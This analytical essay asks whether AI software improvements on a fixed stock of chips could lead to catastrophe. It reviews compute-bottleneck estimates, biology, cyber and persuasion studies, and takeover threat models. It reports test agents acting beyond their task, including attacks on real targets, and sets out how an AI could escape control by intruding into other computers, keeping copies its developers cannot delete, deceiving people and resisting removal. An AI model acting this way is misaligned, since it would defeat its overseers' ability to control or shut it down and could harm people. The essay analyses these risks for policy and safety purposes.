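Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade. If companies responded by raising compute per employee more than proportionally, the two inputs are probably substitutes. In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so a doubling of wages relative to the price of compute is associated with about six times as much compute per employee. At that value, scarce compute would not stop an explosion.

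They then changed one assumption. As the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. In the second model, the input that matters is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training run:

Number of experiments = *x* × research compute / training compute

Here *x* accounts for learning from smaller tests. If a run one-thousandth of the full size is just as informative, *x* is 1,000. Although each FLOP became cheaper, training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near full size rose faster than wages. In this version the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not help.

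The second result is much weaker than its precision suggests. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted, so their estimate of the elasticity depends on how staff numbers moved with prices. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which about 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

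The baseline has problems too. With data from 2020 onwards, its elasticity falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their alternative results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and implies a maximum speed-up of about 300-fold with equal weights. Companies may also have bought more compute because bigger models worked better. Their compute per employee would then rise as prices fell, even if compute could not replace researchers.

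The 27 observations therefore can't settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's findings "inconclusive". In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also describe the evidence on compute as mixed. For them, the unresolved issue is whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

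### Smaller experiments

Davidson's first proposal for dealing with the shortage is to learn from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute. He points out that the world's total compute has grown more slowly than the largest training runs, so the world could run fewer near-full-size experiments now than ten years ago. If such experiments were a bottleneck, he argues, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

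That is a good argument against needing full-size experiments, but it is weaker evidence that progress could continue on fixed chips, because total compute for experiments was growing throughout. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that "small" experiments at leading companies are now much larger than they used to be. An experiment on hundreds of modern GPUs is tiny beside a full training run but enormous by the standards of a few years ago. He thinks experiments of this size reveal methods that look useless in smaller tests, and he attributes perhaps 99% of past gains to such methods.

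A commenter on the LessWrong forum objected to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* on the grounds that the three largest advances Josephson identified all began at tiny scale. The first transformers support this objection, since they took little compute to train. But AI researchers would still need to know which small-scale results to trust.

This reply works only if the useful size of an experiment keeps shrinking as software improves. If researchers can learn from runs a thousandth of the full size, they get a thousand times as many experiments, but only once. A fixed value of Whitfill and Wu's *x*, however large, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. Chan and colleagues consider better extrapolation plausible because researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones.

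### Cheaper experiments

Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, rather than compute itself. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so neither input holds back the other.

If he is right, the elasticity no longer matters, because doubling both inputs doubles research effort at any value of σ. The condition for an explosion is again that *r* is above 1. The threefold cut in Ho and Whitfill's estimates would also disappear, because it applies only when labour grows and experiments don't.

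Greater software efficiency reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, but it may not let a company run more experiments if their size has to grow with its leading model. Suppose a company's whole cluster can train one leading model in three months. After efficiency doubles, the company could train an equally good model in half the time, but it will probably use the full three months to train a better one. An experiment a tenth the size of that run still takes a tenth of its compute. Whitfill and Wu leave software efficiency out of their count of experiments because it reduces the compute needed for research and training by the same factor.

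Davidson's argument works only if lessons from the old model carry over to the better one. A freeze on new chips might make this slightly more likely. Methods whose results depend on scale surprised researchers when training runs used far more compute than their experiments had, but with a fixed stock of chips, the physical compute used in the largest run would stop growing. Models would still become more capable, though, and researchers might need new kinds of experiment to improve them.

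### Better choice of experiments

Good researchers waste fewer experiments, and Davidson expects very capable AI systems to be much better at this. They could design more informative tests, think of better ideas and stop failing runs early. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one. Economic estimates of the elasticity leave out this effect because they are based on the number of workers, not on how well or how fast each one thinks.

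AI systems seem to be improving at research judgement. According to Anthropic figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. But Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the figures cover individual decisions, which are easier to compare than whole research programmes.

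Choosing better experiments can also speed up research only so much. If one experiment in twenty now teaches researchers something useful, choosing perfectly could make research at most twenty times more productive per chip. More informative experiments could raise that limit, but some uncertainty would remain until researchers ran them. This reply therefore supports a fast start more than it supports acceleration through many rounds of improvement.

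### Doubts about estimates from other industries

Davidson gives several reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7. Studies of manufacturing compare companies whose ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but an explosion would raise it by many powers of ten, a range over which nobody has tested the formula. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, and an elasticity of 1 describes long-run economic growth well. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have plenty of. Davidson thinks fast AI systems might make such changes to research in days or weeks.

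These are good reasons not to rely on 0.7, but they don't show that the true figure is higher. The long-run comparison is weaker than it looks, because businesses that reorganise production often buy different machines, which a freeze would prevent. Davidson's extreme example, in which AI systems replace experiments entirely by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning, is also limited by hardware. Those systems would run on the same chips and use far more compute than running the network directly.

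He then works backwards to the elasticity from the maximum speed of progress he finds plausible. Economic estimates of the elasticity run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit progress to between 2 and 100 times its present pace. Given everything that unlimited researchers could try, he finds a limit below 10 implausible and a limit below 30 somewhat implausible. He therefore prefers an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He bases this judgement on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and admits that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

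He adds that a company needs only one route to better AI that doesn't require compute-heavy experiments, such as improved scaffolding, so the route with the highest elasticity would determine the pace of progress. That seems right for individual improvements, although a route that needs few experiments might soon stop producing gains.

Davidson concludes that scarce compute would probably become a bottleneck only after labour had grown by several powers of ten. In the table above, the results for elasticities of 0.83 and 1 already differ threefold when labour has grown a thousandfold, so scarce compute would have some effect earlier. Davidson puts the chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year, on existing hardware, at 10% to 40%. Even at a high elasticity, time would be another limit. Ho and Whitfill point out that unlimited copies of the best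 researcher could not finish the work in five minutes, because experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

### What would tell the two models apart

In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, the size of the largest training run has no effect on research. In their alternative, if that run grows tenfold while research compute stays the same, a company can do only a tenth as many useful experiments. A company could check which model is closer to the truth by testing a large set of methods at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of full size, and then at full size, and repeating the comparison as its largest runs grew. The results would favor the baseline if the smallest tests were still enough to pick the right methods, and the alternative if reliable tests had to grow with the largest run. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments of this kind, but only companies with enough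 compute for a leading training run can do the full-size tests.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers alone gives no gain at an elasticity of substitution of zero, a 38% gain at 0.7 and a 47% gain at 2.58. Managers' answers might reveal an elasticity near zero, but they could hardly distinguish 0.7 from 2.58.

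With a hundred times as much labour, progress would be about 4 times faster if the elasticity of substitution is 0.7 and about 35 times faster if it is 2.58, so the difference would be easy to see. A company couldn't hire that many people for a trial, but it could use AI systems to supply the labour. The trial would have to hold compute for experiments fixed. For now, it would work only on narrow tasks that AI systems can do without help, such as making a training program run faster.

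## Whether a capable system must take over hardware to cause a catastrophe

If software kept improving on a fixed stock of chips, the same machines would run more capable programs. A program can hurt people only through something physical, such as a person who follows its instructions or a machine it controls. The argument therefore still depends on its other two premises, that such programs would have dangerous abilities and that they could use them without taking over hardware.

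AI could cause harm in four main ways. A person could misuse a model, a model could attack computer networks, a model could persuade people to act, or AI systems could pursue their own aims. In each case, something different does the physical work, and different people control it beforehand.

### People who misuse a model

A model does not need to take over hardware for a person to misuse it to cause a catastrophe. The model gives advice and controls only the computers it runs on, while the person does the physical work and supplies the tools and materials. It is less clear that the advice makes much difference, because a skilled person may not need it and an unskilled one may not be able to use it.

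Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this question. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts biology laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly chose 77 to have access to leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. All the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

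Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. People with models also got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

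Too few people finished for the main comparison to provide much evidence either way. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled estimate is more informative, and its upper end makes a very large effect unlikely for models of that date. However, the researchers added that analysis after the low completion rates had weakened their planned one.

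The participants' records suggest two obstacles, the models' errors and the novices' lack of manual skill. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials, and novices didn't know enough to notice. Better software could remove the first obstacle, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video shows how to do things that are hard to describe in text. A better model might teach manual skills better, but a person would still have to acquire them.

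The trial could understate the danger, since models have improved since mid-2025 and people are getting better at using them. Trained biologists might also gain more than novices, because they can recognise a bad answer. The trial could also overstate the danger, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants never had to combine the five tasks into one project. Someone who completed all five would still be far from able to kill large numbers of people.

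### Attacks on computer networks

A network attack does its damage through other people's machines. The attacker needs a connection to them and a way past their defences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures models' ability to do this with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to break into.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10. The newer version also solved another range, Cooling Tower, in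 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower is more relevant to physical harm because it involves *operational technology*, the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Neither range had anyone defending it. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved it without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

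A lack of new chips would hardly limit an attack that costs a few hundred dollars, because the attack takes a tiny share of the computing power that companies already own.

The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human or AI team responded to the intrusion, the software patches dated from before September 2026, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because more computing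 time or a human partner could improve the results, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The tests are good evidence that current models can take control of computers, but much weaker evidence that this could lead to mass harm. Taking over a research company's network does not by itself injure anyone. An attacker trying to kill many people would have to reach equipment whose failure is deadly, disable it in many places at about the same time, and stop the owners from repairing it or returning to manual operation. Even the WannaCry attack on hospitals did far less harm than that.

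The results also can't show that better methods alone produced the new abilities, since OpenAI may have trained its newer models on more chips. The improvement between the two versions of Anthropic's model is closer to a pure software gain, although additional training also uses compute.

### Persuasion

A model can also get things done by convincing people to do them. Those people use their own bodies, money and equipment, and they remain in control of all three. Vinge's prisoner escapes this way, by giving his slower masters helpful advice.

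*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total, that compared AI systems with human persuaders. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped to choose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved them by about 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

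Most of the AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to have come from speed. The systems answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the systems write as slowly and briefly as a person, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when a partner had made things up.

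Another of the experiments measured donations rather than opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by less than 7 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, the fundraising conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

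Giving away part of a small bonus is also very different from helping to cause a catastrophe, which most people would refuse to do if they understood it. A persuader would have to hide the purpose or find the rare person who shared it. The experiments offer a little evidence that a system could hide its purpose, because listeners failed to notice false claims. They don't test whether it could find willing helpers, although a system that can talk to thousands of people at once needs only a few to agree. Hackenburg and colleagues also list barriers to persuasion: messaging services check who their users are, and few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes in a written argument with a stranger.

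### AI systems with aims of their own

In the other three cases a person usually supplies the purpose. Loss of control is a different case. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the American research organisation RAND define it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition is broader than lasting loss of human control because it includes failures that people later correct.

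A system with its own aims would have to affect the physical world through existing means: breaking into machines, persuading or hiring people, or using equipment that someone had already connected to it. Unlike a chatbot used by a criminal, it would also have to keep itself running while people tried to stop it.

Some AI systems have already gone beyond what their operators intended. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes one of the institute's own cyber tests, in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) took sustained action against real people outside the limits of their task. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

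An agent that oversteps during a test may have no aim that would last beyond it. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. The institute responded by pausing its riskiest tests and tightening its controls, so people remained in control. These incidents show that agents can act on machines their operators didn't intend them to touch, but they provide little evidence about whether a system could stay out of people's reach once they had noticed.

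### Three degrees of takeover

"Taking over hardware" can mean anything from a burglary on a network to the seizure of a country's power stations. It helps to separate three degrees:

1. *Assigned computers.* The system runs only on machines that its operators gave it, and affects the world through what it tells people or through equipment they connected to it.
2. *Intrusion.* The system uses other people's connected computers without their permission.
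3. *Industrial control.* The system controls the chip factories, power supply or robots that make machines and keep them working.

Running on assigned computers is no takeover at all, and industrial control plainly is one. Intrusion is the disputed case.

The best reason not to count intrusion as taking over hardware is that the intruder only sends data to a machine and changes which program it runs, which is an ordinary change of software. The machine stays in its owner's building, and the owner can unplug it. On this view, a catastrophe that AI caused entirely by sending data over existing cables would be a software catastrophe.

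There are two better reasons to count intrusion as hardware takeover. The owner's ability to unplug the machine offers little protection if the owner doesn't know about the intruder or depends on the machine. Intrusion also gives the system more compute. A system that could quietly add thousands of other people's machines would no longer be limited to a fixed stock of chips, even if nobody built more. The definition of hardware takeover given at the start includes intrusion as a modest form.

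Some cases are hard to classify as takeovers. If an AI system earns money and rents servers, it has taken over nothing, because the owner agreed, but it may have as much computing power as one that stole access to servers. If it tricks an employee into revealing a password, that looks like intrusion, because the employee did not mean to hand over the machine. If a criminal orders a model to break into a network, the criminal is responsible, but the model still controls the machines while it works.

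Robots make it harder to separate computer intrusion from control of industrial machinery, because an intrusion would be enough to take over a factory robot that accepts updates over a network. The more such robots people install, the smaller the step from controlling computers to controlling physical work. RAND warns policymakers that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It also expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger if robot owners applied them properly.

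The table shows the least that each route requires.

| Route | What does the physical work | Who controls it beforehand | Least degree required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person's hands, tools and materials | That person | Assigned computers |
| Network attack | Connected equipment | Its owners | Intrusion |
| Persuasion | People and the equipment they operate | Those people | Assigned computers |
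| AI systems with their own aims | Any of these | Their owners or operators | Assigned computers, if people cooperate |

### Mass harm

Mass harm does not require an AI system to take over hardware. When a person misuses a model, that person can provide everything physical, and the chips that run the model need not change. Anyone who denies that software alone could lead to mass harm therefore has to either dispute the second premise, by arguing that software won't become capable enough to make the decisive difference, or count the person's hands as hardware.

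The trial of novices somewhat supports the first of those replies for mid-2025 models. It gives much less support for far more capable models, because wrong answers were one of the two obstacles and better software can correct them. Anyone trying to cause a disaster would still need manual skill, materials and a place to work. These are serious obstacles for a lone amateur but smaller ones for a well-funded group that already has a laboratory and trained staff. No public trial has yet measured how much AI would help such a group.

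People may also deliberately give AI systems control of dangerous equipment. Wood notes that when software helps to operate weapons, people usually remain "in the loop", approving each decision, but that some military leaders want them only "on the loop", supervising and able to step in, so that the weapons can react faster. A RAND report that The Sociable summarises includes a scenario that begins with a government bringing AI into its decisions about nuclear weapons. An error or a hostile act by such a system could kill millions of people with equipment its operators had given it. The danger would come from the decision to connect the system, and better software would contribute mainly by making that decision more tempting.

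### Whether lasting control needs factories and robots

Lasting loss of control is harder to bring about, because the AI systems have to survive the reaction. One argument is that this requires control of industry, because people generate the electricity, replace failed parts, mine the materials and make the chips. The writer Elias says that if everyone vanished, data centres would rust, factories would stop, and driverless taxis would run low on charge with no human supervisors to help them. He adds that this might soon change.

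RAND researchers similarly concluded, according to The Sociable, that an AI system would need four things to threaten humanity's existence: the aim of causing extinction, access to key computer-controlled physical systems, the ability to keep operating without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people to get help and avoid detection. A RAND scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out the species would be much harder than many people assume.

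The argument that an AI system must take over hardware first is strong for extinction. A system that killed everyone while it still depended on people would soon stop working, so it would need robots and factories beforehand, or it would have to accept shutting down too.

The argument is much weaker for outcomes in which people survive. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne list four outcomes that others often treat as one: extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but leave people much freedom in their private lives. There would still be people to do the maintenance in all of these except extinction.

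Elias's own comparison to gut bacteria illustrates the difference between being necessary and being in control. The bacteria are necessary to the person who carries them and have some influence on mood and appetite, but they don't run the person's life. Humans might similarly remain necessary to a technological system that they no longer direct. Rulers have always depended on workers who could, in principle, have refused to work all at once.

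An AI system could obtain that cooperation by paying people, deceiving them, threatening them, or allying itself with a group that wanted power. Most of the people who kept it running might not know they were doing so, since a technician who replaces a part in a data centre rarely knows what every program there is doing. People could also openly give the system control of something it managed better than they did, and then find that they could not take it back. The definition of lasting loss of control leaves out the slower drift into dependence, but this case would differ because the system would be resisting its removal.

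A system that depended on people would still be vulnerable. If people understood the situation and could coordinate, they could cut the power, stop delivering parts or refuse to sell the system computing time. A system without industrial control would have to prevent either the understanding or the coordination, possibly for decades. The persuasion experiments offer little evidence that a system could influence people for that long, since almost nine-tenths of the effect on opinions had disappeared within a year, although a system in constant contact with people could repeat its arguments.

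Lasting loss of control is therefore possible in principle without a takeover of hardware, but the system would need a great deal of human help, willing or unwitting, over a long time. Breaking into other computers would make it easier, because the system could keep copies of itself where its developers couldn't delete them. Industrial control would remove the need for human help altogether.

### A dangerous system before mass production of chips

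In an online post, Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen consider whether a leading developer could build a "takeover-capable" AI system before AI had greatly increased chip production. They call a system takeover-capable if, with some reasonable group of allies, it would have more than a 25% chance of seizing de facto control of most resources, supposing that nobody else had powerful AI. The allies could be the system's own developers or a hostile government, so a system could qualify even if people did all the physical work.

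They define a great increase in production as AI labour or income from AI raising the output of computing power more than tenfold above its long-term trend. They think that if AI systems that outperform the best human experts arrive before 2040, there is about a 75% chance that takeover-capable AI would be feasible without such an increase, and about a 60% chance that it would actually arrive before one.

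The order matters because expanding chip production would give the rest of the world warning and influence. It would also slow progress, since new chip factories take years to build. A developer whose AI was transforming the chip industry could hardly hide how powerful it was. The developer would also depend on outside companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, which makes equipment for chip factories, so the Netherlands might gain a say in what happened next. If dangerous systems came before this expansion, the world would not get the delay, warning or influence it would bring.

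Greenblatt and Mallen's 75% estimate allows for new hardware. A developer could buy many more chips from existing factories, or pay for factories to switch from phone chips to AI chips. There was a lot of room for this when they wrote, because AI took only about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the largest maker of such chips. The estimate also includes cases where software improves quickly without each improvement speeding up the next, perhaps because of a single large advance like the one that produced reasoning models.

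A commenter objected that if nobody else in the world could have powerful AI, any leading developer or large country would already have an enormous advantage, and its present systems might pass the 25% test with no new abilities. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was awkward and offered another, under which a system is takeover-capable once no plausible action taken within a few months by institutions still under human control could prevent a takeover. This version is closer to lasting loss of control because it depends on whether people could still recover. But it is hard to say what counts as plausible, and the commenter asked what plausible action could ever stop a determined country such as China from developing powerful AI in the long run.

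The commenter also objected that chips, spending and algorithms had historically grown together, and saw no reason why algorithms should start to improve faster than the others just as systems were becoming able to take over. Greenblatt replied by estimating that algorithms had recently improved 3-fold to 4-fold a year, while chips for research grew about 4-fold and effective research labour about 1.6-fold. He guessed that researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute. From this he concluded that software could probably sustain its own acceleration, and he gave that about a 50% chance.

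He later marked part of the calculation as wrong and pointed to another commenter's version, which gave about 0.9, or about 0.99 if algorithms improve 4-fold a year. Both are just below 1, the value at which progress would speed itself up. Neither figure includes an adjustment like Davidson and Houlden's for more capable AI researchers, which could roughly double both figures.

Greenblatt and Mallen add that a system might not be takeover-capable only because it lacks the chips to run enough copies of itself. This matters a great deal when the stock of chips is fixed. Better software would let each chip run more copies, but breaking into other people's computers would ease the shortage faster. A system short of chips would therefore have a motive to take over hardware even if the rest of its plan worked entirely through people.

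## How the answer changes with the definition of hardware

Two people can agree about everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether software alone made it dangerous, because they define hardware differently. The table shows the answer under each of the four definitions, assuming that nobody makes new chips and no AI system takes over equipment.

| Reading | Can software improve greatly on existing hardware? | Could the improved system cause a catastrophe without a takeover? | Could software alone be enough? |
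|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-chips | Somewhat, and how far is the main dispute | Mass harm, yes, if a person helps. Lasting loss of control is possible in principle but much harder | Possibly |
| Methods | Only when somebody spends compute on the new method | The same | Not strictly alone, but possibly if existing chips supply the compute |
| Design | As on the fixed-chips reading, because new chip designs have no effect until a factory makes the chips | The same | Possibly, with no help from the chip designs |
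| Physical-action | Yes, though fixed hardware limits what it can produce | Only through hardware, which people can supply | Never strictly alone, but it may need nothing new |

The table leaves out the premise that large software improvements would produce dangerous abilities, because the definition of hardware doesn't affect it. A model gives the same answers whether its weights are classed as hardware or software.

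### The fixed-chips reading

If holding hardware fixed means using the same chips, new weights that a company trains on those chips are a software innovation. Whether software can improve greatly without new chips is then an empirical question.

The company can get better weights by finding better methods or by training for longer. If its usual training run takes three months, a two-year run on the same chips would use eight times as much compute. If researchers first spent two years finding better methods at the past rate, they would gain another 6-fold to 9-fold, and the two changes together would multiply effective compute by about 50 to 70. But another eightfold increase from longer training would require a sixteen-year run, so nearly all later progress would have to come from better methods. Whether that progress could speed up depends on *r* and on the elasticity of substitution between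 researchers and compute, and the evidence on both is inconclusive.

The reason for holding hardware fixed is to find out whether AI could become dangerous without more computing power. A weapon that someone builds with a model's advice doesn't count as new hardware in this sense, because it adds nothing to the model's abilities. If "new hardware" instead covers every manufactured object, building the weapon would break the condition, but growing a disease with old equipment would not.

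### The methods reading

If software means only methods, an algorithm does nothing until someone uses compute to run it. The transformer architecture, for example, could not predict words until researchers had trained a model with it. Software alone is therefore never strictly enough, but the same is true of any method, including a recipe.

The methods reading becomes more useful if existing chips may supply the compute. It then gives a smaller figure for software progress than the fixed-chips reading, because it excludes gains from longer training. In the example above, it counts only the 6-fold to 9-fold gain, about half of the total in doublings. The company's model is equally capable on either reading. Anyone who quotes a rate of "software progress" for a fixed stock of chips should therefore say whether it includes longer runs.

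The methods reading is least helpful when the weights already exist. Under this reading, if a criminal uses a published model to plan an attack, the danger comes from a training run that may have ended years earlier, which doesn't help anyone prevent the attack.

### The design reading

On the design reading, a better chip design counts as software progress as soon as an AI system finishes it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) helps show how much this adds, because it separates chip research from both AI software and chip manufacturing. It describes three feedback loops in which AI systems' work leads to better AI systems or more of them.

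| Feedback loop | Work that AI would do | Main delay | Room to raise effective compute | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 10¹²-fold | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 10⁶-fold | About 65% |
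| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years to build a factory | About 10⁵-fold using energy captured on Earth | About 80% |

Forethought calls the figures very rough, and the probabilities leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The software figure combines a 10⁵-fold gain to match the brain's learning efficiency with a guess of another 10⁷-fold beyond that. (The essay's summary gives a total of 10¹³ instead of 10¹².) The chip technology figure is also uncertain, because only about a hundredfold gain seems available with the present kind of chip, and the rest would need chips close to Landauer's limit, a physical minimum for the energy used in ordinary computing steps.

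On the design reading, the software and chip-technology loops both count as software, so the room for software progress rises from about 10¹²-fold to 10¹⁸-fold. But none of the extra gain can be used until a factory makes the new chips. If chip production has stopped, the answer is therefore the same as on the fixed-chips reading. If factories are still running, the gain takes many months to arrive.

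Hardware delays also matter when chip production continues. Forethought argues that even if AI automated chip research and software research at the same time, software could drive most of the early progress because its development cycle is shorter. So a dangerous system that appeared within months of automation would probably depend little on AI-designed chips. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and chips drive the next acceleration. In that case, software alone could produce a catastrophe only if the thousandfold gain were enough.

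Chip research is also hard to classify as software. Forethought describes it as virtual work but adds that researchers must do physical hardware experiments. The delay before the research affects chip production also varies. A factory can often start making a new NVIDIA design at once, whereas ASML's research leads to new machines that somebody must build and install before they can help produce chips. Forethought calls the division into three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary".

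### The physical-action reading

On the physical-action reading, every catastrophe needs hardware, because instructions harm nobody until something acts on them. By this standard, a general who orders a massacre also needs hardware, in the form of soldiers, but that is no reason to worry less about the general.

The hardware need not be new or under the AI system's control, because people already have hands and tools. In the version of the model that Growiec fitted to US data, machines and human physical labour are perfect substitutes. Under that assumption, a system with willing or deceived helpers does not need robots, because workers can replace them. Growiec made the assumption to describe an economy, and it overstates what human hands can do in some tasks, such as making chips.

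In Growiec's model, once software can do all the cognitive work, compute becomes the scarce input and long-run growth comes from accumulating more of it. An AI system would therefore need new hardware to expand without limit, though it would not need any for a single act of mass harm.

### A data centre rewired overnight

Suppose a company owns a data centre full of rewirable chips (FPGAs). Its engineers load a new configuration overnight, and the data centre then runs the company's model ten times faster, with the same weights and the same chips. The case is hypothetical, since AI developers mostly use GPUs and TPUs, which can't be rewired in this way.

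Under the fixed-chips definition, this is a software improvement, because the company can now run ten times as many copies of the model without manufacturing any new chips.

On the methods reading, the verdict depends on why the model is faster. If the new circuits skip unnecessary arithmetic that the old ones did, each answer takes fewer FLOP and the method has improved. If they do the same arithmetic faster, each answer takes as many FLOP as before, and the data centre supplies ten times as much compute per day. Closing the chip factories would therefore not be enough to hold compute fixed.

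On the design reading, the configuration is software because it is a circuit design, and it takes effect without the usual wait for a factory. But the gain is limited because the chips contain a fixed number of logic units. A second tenfold improvement would probably be much harder to find, and eventually the engineers would need new chips.

The answer is unclear under the physical-action reading. The configuration is software because it is a set of instructions, but Growiec and his co-authors count a faster chip as more hardware. The choice matters in their formulas because extra compute adds to both hardware and digital software, while better programs add only to digital software. Total output would therefore rise more if the gain counted as compute.

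The engineers' work is not a takeover on any reading. If the model rewired the chips it was already running on, it would still control only the equipment it had been given, but loading the configuration into another company's FPGAs without permission would be an intrusion.

### Whether the dispute is only verbal

All four readings describe the same data centre, with the same chips and the same tenfold gain. Someone might conclude that people who seem to disagree about the world here disagree only about words.

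A common test is to stop using the disputed words and see whether any disagreement remains. One person might say that software alone can never be enough, because algorithms need compute, and another that it might be, because old chips can train new weights. If both give the same answer when asked how dangerous today's computers could become if factories never made another chip, their dispute was verbal. But Davidson disagrees with Erdil and Barnett about how far AI researchers could make up for scarce experiments. That dispute would remain whatever words they used, because the two sides expect different things to happen.

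The definition of hardware therefore mostly determines which question is being asked. It still matters in rules, because a ban on "new hardware" might or might not cover the rewired data centre.

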